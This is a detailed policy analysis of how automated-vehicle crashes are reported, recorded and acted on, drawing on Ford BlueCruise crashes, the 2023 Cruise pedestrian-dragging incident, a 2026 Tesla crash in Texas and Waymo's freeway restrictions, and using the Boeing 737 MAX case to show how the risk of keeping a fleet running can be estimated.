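Ford was already collecting data from these cars. One program recorded speed and whether BlueCruise was on, and another recorded whether drivers were watching the road. Neither alerted Ford when an airbag deployed. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically, but the crash data sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

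Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. At most two began with telematics, the data that a car transmits to its manufacturer. Ford learned of most incidents in other ways, mainly through its insurance service program.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 capability to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash the order covers. Much of the technology is already in use. The European Union has required automatic crash notification in cars since 2018, and 16 manufacturers offer it free on at least some of their 2024 models in the United States. The recommended system would also have to transmit whether the automation was on, which the Philadelphia car did not do.

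The NTSB's recommendation would not help with cars already on the road. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars should have to identify and report their crashes, which could cover many of the cars already in use. At present, a company that chooses not to collect crash data has fewer crashes to report, and it isn't considered late in reporting crashes it doesn't know about.

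In response to comments on its definition of notice, NHTSA kept the definition and pointed out that it already includes information from any source. Ford's crashes revealed that the information may never reach the manufacturer, and the definition does not solve that problem.

### What the counts measure

The NTSB compared manufacturers' Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, eight filed 10 to 31 each, and nine filed fewer than ten each.

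Many companies besides Tesla sell such cars. A study of manufacturers that represent 80% of the US passenger fleet, not including Tesla, found that 54% of their 2023 models could keep themselves centered in a lane. Those cars also have adaptive cruise control, so they are capable of Level 2. The NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported.

The number of reports a manufacturer files is roughly the product of three things:

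reports = miles driven with the system on × reportable crashes per mile × share of those crashes the manufacturer learns about.

The number of crashes a company reports depends on how far its fleet drives and how many of its crashes it learns about, as well as on how safe its system is. Suppose company A's system drives a billion miles and has 200 reportable crashes. A learns of 95% of them through telematics and files 190 reports. Company B's system drives 100 million miles and has 40 crashes, but B learns of only 10% of them and files four reports. A has filed almost 50 times as many reports as B. Dividing by miles narrows the gap, but B still looks nearly five times as safe as A, although its true crash rate is twice as high.

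Telematics, the source of 83% of Tesla's reports, explains much of Tesla's lead but probably not all of it. Other sources produced about 415 of Tesla's reports, still four times the runner-up's total from all sources. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that the counts are unfair because all Teslas have the system and therefore drive more miles with it than any other make. Higher mileage may well explain much of the remaining lead, but a higher crash rate could also contribute, and the reports alone are not enough to separate the two.

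Driverless fleets are easier to compare because their operators normally monitor every car and know about nearly every crash. Mileage is the main missing information. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require each fleet's monthly miles by location, and the NTSB had already recommended mileage reporting for automated vehicles in 2017. Virginia's transportation department pointed out to NHTSA that California already collects mileage itself, and warned that more states may set up their own programs if the federal requirements shrink.

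NHTSA declined, saying that the order is an early-warning system, not designed to rank technologies, and that it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. That is good enough for a single alarming crash, but early warning also depends on noticing when reports increase. If a company's reports double in a month, the cause could be a bad software release or a fleet that has doubled in size, and NHTSA cannot tell which without requesting the mileage.

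The public records also need a lot of cleaning before anyone can count them. IIHS excluded a quarter of the unique records it examined for its study of driverless cars, because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving or there had been no crash. It also complained of duplicate records with conflicting details and of narratives that companies had blacked out entirely.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

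The order did not require Waymo to report that its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, because they hit no one. It also doesn't require a report when a car enters a flooded road or a construction closure without a collision. NHTSA can investigate such behavior only if it learns about it some other way. In the school-bus case, it acted on a media report.

Violations involving school buses are among the easier incidents to get reported, because a school district has reason to watch for them and can count them. When a driverless car runs a red light on an empty street at night, the company may have the only record.

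Some commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to require reports of near misses. NHTSA refused because this would add to companies' work. It noted that manufacturers must still report safety defects under a separate law. But they usually do so after investigating the problem themselves, which took Waymo ten weeks with the school buses. California's new notices of noncompliance help only if a police officer sees the violation.

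Under a rule that covers only crashes, a company could legally leave every harmless event unreported. This gap matters most for faults that produce several harmless events for each death.

### Designing a better trigger

Reporting triggers based on harm are easy to check, but harm depends partly on luck. The same mistake may dent a bumper or kill a cyclist. A low threshold therefore catches more faults early, but it also produces more reports to read. The extra work is modest, since NHTSA estimates that three-quarters of reports take an analyst 15 minutes each. IIHS suggested a shorter procedure for mild crashes in case they are useful for finding defects. Using it for Level 2 tow-aways would have cut the paperwork while still getting those crashes reported.

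How fast a report needs to arrive depends on how much the fleet drives in the meantime. In the earlier example of a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week, a fault that appears once per 20 million miles will recur on average 0.03 times in one day, 0.14 times in five days and 0.8 times in four weeks. Moving the deadline from one day to five therefore adds much less risk than leaving the manufacturer unaware of the crash for a month. For cars that can transmit data, it would make sense to count the deadline from the crash. A brief automatic alert could come first, with a fuller report some days later.

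Mileage would be most useful if companies broke it down by software release as well as by place, so that NHTSA could see whether problems began with an update. Operators of driverless fleets already have these numbers, but manufacturers of privately owned cars may not. An estimate of the share of crashes those manufacturers detect would be just as useful.

Near misses are the hardest to define. A car that brakes hard and narrowly avoids hitting a child may have done exactly what it should, and a rule that covered every such event would overwhelm the agency with reports of correct driving. It would be more practical to require reports of a short list of specific violations, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm out or entering a closed road. The list would miss dangerous behavior that nobody had foreseen, so companies would also need to pass on complaints and police notices that fall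 outside it.

Publishing the reports lets outsiders find patterns that NHTSA has missed, but it also gives companies a reason to search less thoroughly for their own failures. When people rank companies by raw counts, the company with the best detection will tend to look the worst. NHTSA could weaken that incentive by publishing mileage and detection rates next to the counts. It could also keep near-miss reports confidential for a limited time while it checks them. There is less reason to withhold crash narratives. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential, and other companies may need those details to check whether their own cars would fail in the same way.

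## Preserving the recordings and disclosing them

A company can report a crash on time and still be unable to explain it. To find the cause, investigators need recordings that they can read and that cover the right systems at the right moments. They also need the company to tell them promptly what it already knows.

### What an investigator needs

After a crash involving automation, a complete record would include:

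- the versions of the software and the map in the car,
- whether the automation was on, and every change of mode before the crash,
- what any driver did with the pedals and steering wheel, and where the driver was looking,
- the raw data from cameras, radar and other sensors,
- the objects the software detected, how it classified them and how confident it was,
- what the software planned to do and what the car then did,
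- any alerts, and whether the driver actually received them, and
- messages to and from remote assistance, together with what the adviser could see.

Investigators need both the raw sensor data and the software's list of the objects it detected, because comparing them helps locate the fault. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whom its cameras filmed clearly. The software may have missed her, mistaken her for something else, or recognized her but planned badly, and each fault needs a different repair.

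The recording also has to start early enough. A car at 72 mph covers 211 feet in two seconds, so a two-second recording may begin when it is almost too late to brake. Twenty seconds would cover the last 0.4 miles. The recording must continue after the impact too, since an automated car may start moving again.

### What two Fords recorded

The NTSB ended up with very different records from the two Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024 while running BlueCruise, although both were the same model.

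| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | 5 seconds before impact | 5 seconds before impact |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds before, 1 second after, one image | 5 seconds before, 1 second after, one image |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | 2 seconds before, 1 usable second after |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Stopped 5.5 minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |

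The BlueCruise module stores what the sensors detected and images of the road ahead. Because it recorded nothing in San Antonio, investigators could not find out whether the car had detected the stopped Honda. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power. The NTSB never established why the module failed.

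In Philadelphia the module worked. Its data show that the car's combined radar and camera system detected the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, about 42 feet away, but its confidence was too low to trigger braking. In the last 0.2 seconds the system requested a collision warning. Nobody knows whether the driver received it, because the module records only the request. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash. The NTSB wanted to know whether that car had hidden them from the Ford's sensors until it moved away, but two seconds of data were too little to tell.

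The driver-monitoring software classified the Philadelphia driver as attentive, with high confidence, and recorded her eyes as on the road for all five seconds. The module's single image shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the NTSB concluded she had probably been using her phone. An investigator with only the software's classification would have believed she was watching the road.

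Police in both cities downloaded the airbag module's data themselves, but it holds no information about BlueCruise. Only Ford could retrieve and decrypt the data from the other modules, and it needed a special tool from a supplier for one of them. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could even have told whether BlueCruise was on. Ford did help, but investigators should not have to rely on a manufacturer to read the evidence about its own product.

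### The federal recorder rule

A federal regulation called Part 563 sets minimum requirements for event data recorders, which in both Fords were part of the airbag module. It does not require cars to have a recorder, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models have one. The rule used to require five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings per second. In December 2024, NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings per second, which raised the required number of readings of a value such as speed from about 10 to about 200. The amendment took effect on January 17, 2025.

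The amended rule still does not require recorders to register automation, such as whether the car was steering itself. Even if NHTSA added automation to the required data, a 20-second recording would be shorter than the Standing General Order's 30-second window, so it would not show that a system had switched off 25 seconds before impact.

The European Union already requires more of vehicle recorders, which, according to the NTSB, must store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the last 30 seconds. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. It covers adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, the two parts of partial automation, though it doesn't mention partial automation by name.

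The NTSB has asked for similar data in the United States since 2017, after it investigated a fatal Level 2 crash in Williston, Florida. It made three recommendations:

- H-17-37 asked the Transportation Department to define the data that investigators need to understand an automated system's part in a crash.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to make the data readily available to federal investigators.
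- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard data format and to require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with automation on.

In 2020 the NTSB classified the government's response to all three recommendations as unacceptable. NHTSA later planned to consider adding automation data to Part 563, but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendations, again classifying the response as unacceptable, although it acknowledged that the Standing General Order meets much of H-17-40.

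In letters sent that April, the NTSB (2026) set out a replacement, H-26-3, asking NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that new cars capable of Level 2 record at least whether the system was available and engaged, whether it refused to switch on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. Police can already download data from the airbag module, so they might then be able to find out for themselves whether the automation was on. But the list doesn't include detected objects or camera images, so investigators trying to learn why a car failed to brake would still depend on whatever its manufacturer had chosen to record.

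### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. She had entered the crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

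Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Cruise's summary of the analysis, the Cruise car correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and hit her because the Nissan threw her into the Cruise car's path. The software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, but here it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognize that the car was already in that lane.

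A human driver had caused the first collision, but Cruise's software had caused the dragging. For days, Cruise told the public about the first collision and left out the dragging.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors to establish what Cruise had known and when. Cruise (2024) released the firm's report in a filing with the CPUC. The main events of the first night were these:

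| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Within minutes | Cruise has a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 10:04 p.m. | Cruise makes a slowed-down version to show to reporters |
| 12:16 a.m. | Staff draft a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video from nine cameras is ready, but the system notifies nobody |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts to a channel with 77 employees that the car moved after the impact |
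| 6:28 a.m. | Employees receive a link to the full video |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders meet, discuss the dragging and decide not to change the public statement |
| 9:05 a.m. | Cruise briefs the mayor's office |

The statement drafted just after midnight was false, but the people who wrote it did not yet know that. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and had photographed the trail. His photographs reached Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any other employee understood on the night of October 2 that the car had dragged the woman.

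By the morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Communications staff still kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped at once, and several outlets published this claim. Staff deleted it from their talking points only on October 13. One person recalled that the leaders thought Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. The head of communications wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging, and Cruise decided not to answer. Forbes published the story the next day.

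Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and answer their questions. But connection problems disrupted the video in three of the October 3 briefings, and the staff did not say what was missing; Gizmodo quoted Quinn Emanuel's finding that "Cruise employees remained silent" when the picture froze. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its briefing. Cruise employees said that the city's police, fire and transportation agencies saw the full video without trouble and discussed the dragging. The DMV said that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and a forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

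Even with a perfect connection, viewers might have missed the dragging, which was visible in one of the video's nine panes. A Cruise vice president who took part in the briefing for the mayor's office said she didn't know about the dragging at the time and didn't notice it in the video.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. However, Cruise had given NHTSA the full video, which makes it less likely that it meant to hide the dragging from the agency.

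The company's treatment of the public is harder to defend. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argued that Cruise's misleading statements to the public became intentional at some point. The timeline supports him, since senior communications staff knew about the dragging while their team was still telling reporters that the car had stopped. He also noted that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only after GM urged it to, which a poor internet connection cannot explain.

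Some evidence was permanently lost. In the week after October 9, a Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote assistance team in Arizona. According to the interviewer's notes, one had seen and heard "the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One then declined an interview, and the other did not respond. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

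The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November. By January 2024 its chief executive had left, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were making inquiries. Cruise later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA and settled a federal criminal case, and GM ended the robotaxi service.

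### A Tesla in a Texas house

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on where the street ended at a junction, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

Early coverage focused on the car's automation, which the driver had told the sheriff's office he was using. Three days after the crash, the Associated Press story *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams* (Newsday, 2026) began with a Tesla "using an automated driving feature", though it added that the technology's role was unclear. That evening, Tesla's head of AI wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

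Legal action began before the investigators had finished. The victim's daughter and son-in-law sued both Tesla and the driver the next day, according to ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026). By July 2 the driver had been arrested on a manslaughter charge, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

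The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on July 15, gave the first independent account of the car's data and confirmed what Tesla had said about the pedal. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was traveling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. If the car had recorded only whether the system was on, the data would have been badly misleading.

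Some of the coverage then went too far the other way. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reported in its headline that a human had been steering the car, but the NTSB had described only the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. But the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause and described all aspects of the crash as still under investigation. NHTSA also had an open investigation.

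The NTSB's preliminary report does not say why the driver pressed the accelerator, when he began to press it, whether the software was still steering, or whether the car warned him. The Next Web reported that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". If a driver can lose consciousness with a foot on the accelerator while the system remains engaged, Tesla may need to change how the system responds in other Teslas too, even if the software worked as designed.

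Both Tesla and Cruise quickly published accurate evidence that pointed to a human driver. Cruise's video misled people because the company left out what happened next. In June, outsiders could not tell whether Tesla had left out something equally important, because they had not seen the logs.

### The first days after a crash

On the first night, the company should copy everything from the car and its servers before anyone repairs, restarts or updates the vehicle, and it should suspend any automatic deletion. It should keep the exact software and map as well as the recordings. The Philadelphia Ford's map gave a limit of 55 mph in a work zone posted at 45, and a map error contributed to the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. The company should also save internal messages and remote assistance recordings in the same archive. Someone should interview the remote advisers and the staff at the scene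 within days, and the company should make sure investigators can still reach them if they leave.

At least one copy of the recordings should go to someone outside the company. In San Francisco, police let Cruise take its car back to its own facility instead of impounding it, in exchange for the 14-second video. Requiring a complete copy of the data would have been better. If police cannot store or read that much data, they can take a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Investigators could later use the hash to check that they had received the original data.

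Officials should get the full recording as a file, along with a written note that starts with the most serious known facts. A sentence like "Our car dragged her about 20 feet" takes a few seconds to say and doesn't depend on a video connection. The company should also log which version it gave to whom and ask each agency to confirm that it could open the file. Such a log would have shown what the DMV had seen without a forensic review.

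Early statements should separate what a recording shows from what people infer from it. At midnight, Cruise could have said that a short video showed a Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of its car, and that it had not yet recovered the rest of the recording. That statement would have corrected the reports blaming Cruise for the first collision and would still have been true the next morning. In the Texas crash, the accelerator reading came from the car's data, but the claim that the driver caused the crash is an inference that needs more evidence.

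Some early statements will be wrong anyway. The company should correct them the same day and send the correction to everyone who received the original. Cruise's leaders feared that a correction would bring another round of bad publicity, and they were probably right. But too many people knew about the dragging for it to stay secret. One engineer had pointed out that outsiders could compare videos and work out that the car had moved.

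It also helps to have different people handle the evidence and the publicity. Cruise's emergency group was supposed to find out how the crash had happened, but it soon focused on press coverage. The company had a written plan for such incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". A plan for the first night needs to be short enough for tired people to follow.

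Lawyers should be involved from the start, under clear rules. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but it does not make a crash log secret. Engineers can keep a factual record for investigators while the lawyers keep their advice in separate documents. A company can waive privilege, as Cruise did when it published a report marked privileged on every page. The NTSB treats a reply to its safety recommendations as no reply if it is marked confidential or privileged.

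Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some technical details from the public, though not from regulators. Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis, and Smith objected that the company had hidden even the number of cameras on the car. A published version should at least include whatever explains the failure.

Victims' privacy matters too. Cruise's chief executive reportedly wanted to show reporters only four seconds of video, to avoid displaying the woman's injuries. The contractor who photographed the scene believed he was told to keep the pictures out of the usual chat channel to protect her. These were reasonable grounds for not publishing the images, but Cruise could still have described what its car had done. Investigators need the unedited recording, while the public can have a version with faces and injuries obscured and a plain description of what the company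 removed. The victim or the family should hear the facts before reporters do.

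## Deciding whether the fleet keeps running

Finding a cause can take months, and the other cars stay on the road unless someone stops them. So the company, and sometimes a regulator, has to decide what the fleet may do before anyone knows exactly what went wrong.

### The options and who can order them

| Option | Who can order it for a driverless fleet in California |
|---|---|
| Keep driving and watch for repeats | The company |
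| Exclude a place, a time, certain weather or a maneuver | The company or the DMV; for a short emergency, local officials |
| Put human supervisors in the cars | The company; the DMV can force it by withdrawing driverless permits, as it did with Cruise |
| Go back to earlier software | The company |
| Stop the whole fleet | The company; the DMV, by suspending its permits |

A company that owns its cars can choose any of these within hours, but outsiders have fewer choices. The CPUC sets the terms for carrying passengers, with or without fares, so it has power over the ride service but not over tests of empty cars. NHTSA must first build a case for a recall, and the NTSB can only make recommendations. A school district can only make requests, as Austin's did when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during school-bus hours.

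In 2026, California's local emergency officials gained the power to declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if they are already inside, as Sierra Daily News reported. The fleet has two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such a zone helps at a fire or a shooting, but not with a software fault that could appear anywhere.

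Excluding a situation works only if the company can tell where the situation will arise. After the flooded-road incident of April 2026, Waymo relied on tighter weather limits and updated maps, according to NHTSA's letter on the recall. A month later an empty Waymo stopped in flood water in Atlanta, and the company paused its entire service there, as Roy and Gomes (2026) reported. Pausing the whole service gave up more rides, but it didn't depend on predicting which streets would flood.

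Rolling back the software is attractive when an update caused the fault. The school-bus fault came with the August 2025 release, so the previous release would in principle have been free of it. But the construction-zone recall covered software going back more than four years, so Waymo had no good version to return to. A rollback also brings back any faults the newer release had fixed.

Human supervisors let the company keep collecting data on the dangerous situation. However, they get distracted, as the driver in Philadelphia probably did, and a robotaxi company would need thousands of them to keep its whole fleet running, so they are more practical for a small test fleet. Koopman pointed out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars in Austin, or used online bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses.

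### How many repeats to expect

The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected repeats = failures per mile × miles per week × weeks until the fix

If failures happen independently, the probability of at least one repeat is 1 − e^(−expected repeats).

In the earlier example, a fault appears once per 20 million miles in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If a fix takes six weeks and the fleet keeps running at full mileage, the company should expect 4 × 6 / 20 = 1.2 repeats, with a 70% chance of at least one. If it cuts exposure by 90%, it should expect 0.12 repeats, with an 11% chance of at least one.

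Exposure here means miles driven in the conditions that trigger the fault. Halving the fleet, as Cruise did in August 2023, only halves exposure, and in this example would leave a 45% chance of a repeat. Keeping every car off one kind of road might cut exposure much further while losing few rides.

The company knows its weekly mileage, but the failure rate and the time until a fix are much less certain. If the failure rate is estimated from a single event in 20 million miles, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 times the estimate, so the expected number of repeats before the fix could be anywhere from 0.03 to 6.7. Engineers are also guessing how long the fix will take, and they may not have found the cause yet. At the estimated rate, the chance of a repeat rises from 70% to 91% if the fix takes twelve weeks instead of six.

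It therefore makes sense to calculate the result with a pessimistic rate and a late fix as well as with the best estimates. If the company would accept the risk even then, it can keep the fleet running while it learns more. Usually the answer depends on how bad a repeat would be.

### The harm from human drivers

People who can't get a robotaxi still travel, mostly in cars with human drivers, so a fair comparison between pausing the fleet and keeping it running has to include the deaths those drivers cause.

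Suppose one event in ten kills someone, and the fleet's death rate from everything else is half the human rate. At the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 0.26 deaths over the 24 million miles that the fleet covers in six weeks. If the fleet keeps running, the expected toll is 0.12 deaths from the fault and 0.13 from everything else, or 0.25 in total. Stopping and continuing come out almost equal, and a change in any one assumption can decide the matter:

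| Assumption | Expected deaths if the fleet continues | Expected deaths if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| The fleet is otherwise 80% safer than human drivers | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Human drivers replace only 70% of the miles | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Half of the events kill someone | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| The fault is 5.6 times as frequent | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The time until the fix doesn't affect which option is better, because it multiplies both totals by the same amount. But a slow fix makes the wrong choice worse.

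A narrow exclusion can be better than both options. If 90% of the events happen on roads that make up 10% of the fleet's miles, and human drivers take over those miles, the expected number of deaths falls to about 0.16. The benefit shrinks if the cars take more dangerous roads instead. For example, a robotaxi barred from the freeway has to use surface streets, where it meets more pedestrians and intersections.

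The least certain number in this calculation is the fleet's ordinary death rate. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to establish it, especially on freeways. A company that argues against a freeway stand-down by citing lives saved is relying on an extrapolation.

The totals also don't show who is at risk. A road worker in a closed lane doesn't benefit when a passenger rides more safely elsewhere in the city. That is a reason to require a larger expected safety benefit before accepting a known hazard to people who never chose to ride.

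### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving three times in 2026 because they had entered closed lanes or construction zones. The early events are in NHTSA's record of the June recall. On April 11, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing all six on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

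The cars were back on freeways by May 18, when seven of them entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. That was a better condition because the April measures, which were aimed at planned closures and missed signs, did not address another cause of the May failures. The software was also giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

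Waymo told the public that it was pausing freeway rides to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume soon, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. On June 1 its Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars handled construction zones, and on June 8 decided on a recall. In a filing dated June 17, the first full description that NHTSA published, Waymo promised software improvements and new operating procedures but gave no date for completing them.

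The update had started going out the day before. It helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. All the affected cars that could drive without a human had the software by June 29.

Waymo reported to NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, four days before the last car received the update. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return on July 29, and *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) also dates it to late July. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers, but Waymo did not specify this in its filing.

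The problem came back in the fall. Waymo's next recall report lists eight events in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Potter reported that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

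In April and May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of a cluster of events. In the fall, its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes four days after the Burlingame incident, although the company had already recalled the fleet for much the same behavior. The previous fix took six weeks, from the May restriction to the last updated car. At the October pace of eight events in 37 days, or about 1.5 a week, another six weeks on the freeways would have brought about nine more events.

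On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from testing or operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. It found that the cars' repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV noted that the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions after May. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported. Eleven events in under six weeks, after a recall for the same kind of failure, support the DMV's view more than Waymo's.

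The order became public on November 17, and Waymo said it had also suspended freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance. That was the right scope, since the cars there had similar software and faced similar closures. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, so the suspension left most of the service running.

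Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on November 6. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes and covered all 4,488 cars, including those with the newer sixth-generation system. The June recall had covered 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system.

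At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, and its cars stayed off freeways in the meantime, Rivers reported. Trained specialists continued testing on freeways from behind the wheel. The DMV had given no timeline for lifting its restriction.

In June, Waymo judged for itself when its cars were ready to return. The terms are now stricter, and the restriction stays in place until the DMV accepts Waymo's evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their design domain.

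### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, badly miscalculated the risk of letting the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash. On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for such a failure to their flight manuals. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

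That December, FAA staff projected about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. They assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and fly for decades, and that 99 crews in 100 would handle the failure correctly. The House Transportation Committee released the analysis a year later.

The projection of 15 crashes was a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because it covered an enormous amount of flying and implied only a small risk over the next few months. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The roughly 300 MAX aircraft in service that winter flew about 110 aircraft-years in four and a half months, so the implied chance of a second crash in that time was only about 1%.

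On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The crew had begun the prescribed procedure but did not regain control. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other regulators had done so.

The projection's main weakness was its assumed failure rate. Judging from Boeing's deliveries, the MAX had flown roughly 150 aircraft-years before the first crash. One crash in that time is more than 60 times the rate the projection implied. An estimate made because of a crash tends to be too high, and a single crash is weak evidence of the true rate. Even so, a gap that large was a reason to doubt the 1% figure before relying on it.

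The assumption about pilots mattered just as much. If ten crews in 100 had failed to cope, the projected number of accidents would have been ten times as high. Robotaxi companies make a similar assumption when they rely on remote advisers to catch a car's mistakes, as Waymo did with the school bus in Austin.

The committee's final report, in September 2020, criticized the FAA for letting the aircraft keep flying after its analysts had projected more crashes. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, had already told the committee that the decision did not achieve the result it needed to. The FAA relied on a doubtful assumption about crews when it had a safe alternative, which is a stronger criticism than the second crash itself. The crash alone doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, since a sound decision can turn out badly.

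Grounding the 737 MAX would have cost airlines money and delayed passengers, but it would have caused few if any deaths, because most passengers would have flown on other airliners at very little extra risk. Robotaxi companies have a better argument for continuing to operate, because their passengers may switch to a more dangerous form of transport.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

After an incident, the people who decide whether to stop the fleet are under pressure from lost revenue, bad publicity and their own belief in the product. They can reduce the effect of that pressure by agreeing beforehand on what will trigger a restriction. If the trigger is written down, outsiders can also check whether the company kept to it.

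Koopman has suggested something like the point system for human driving licenses, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to take its fleet off the road or exclude the situation from its design domain. He argued that a human who had broken the school-bus rules dozens of times would probably have lost their license, while Waymo faced no visible consequence from state regulators. He also asked whether outsiders should help decide if a fleet keeps running.

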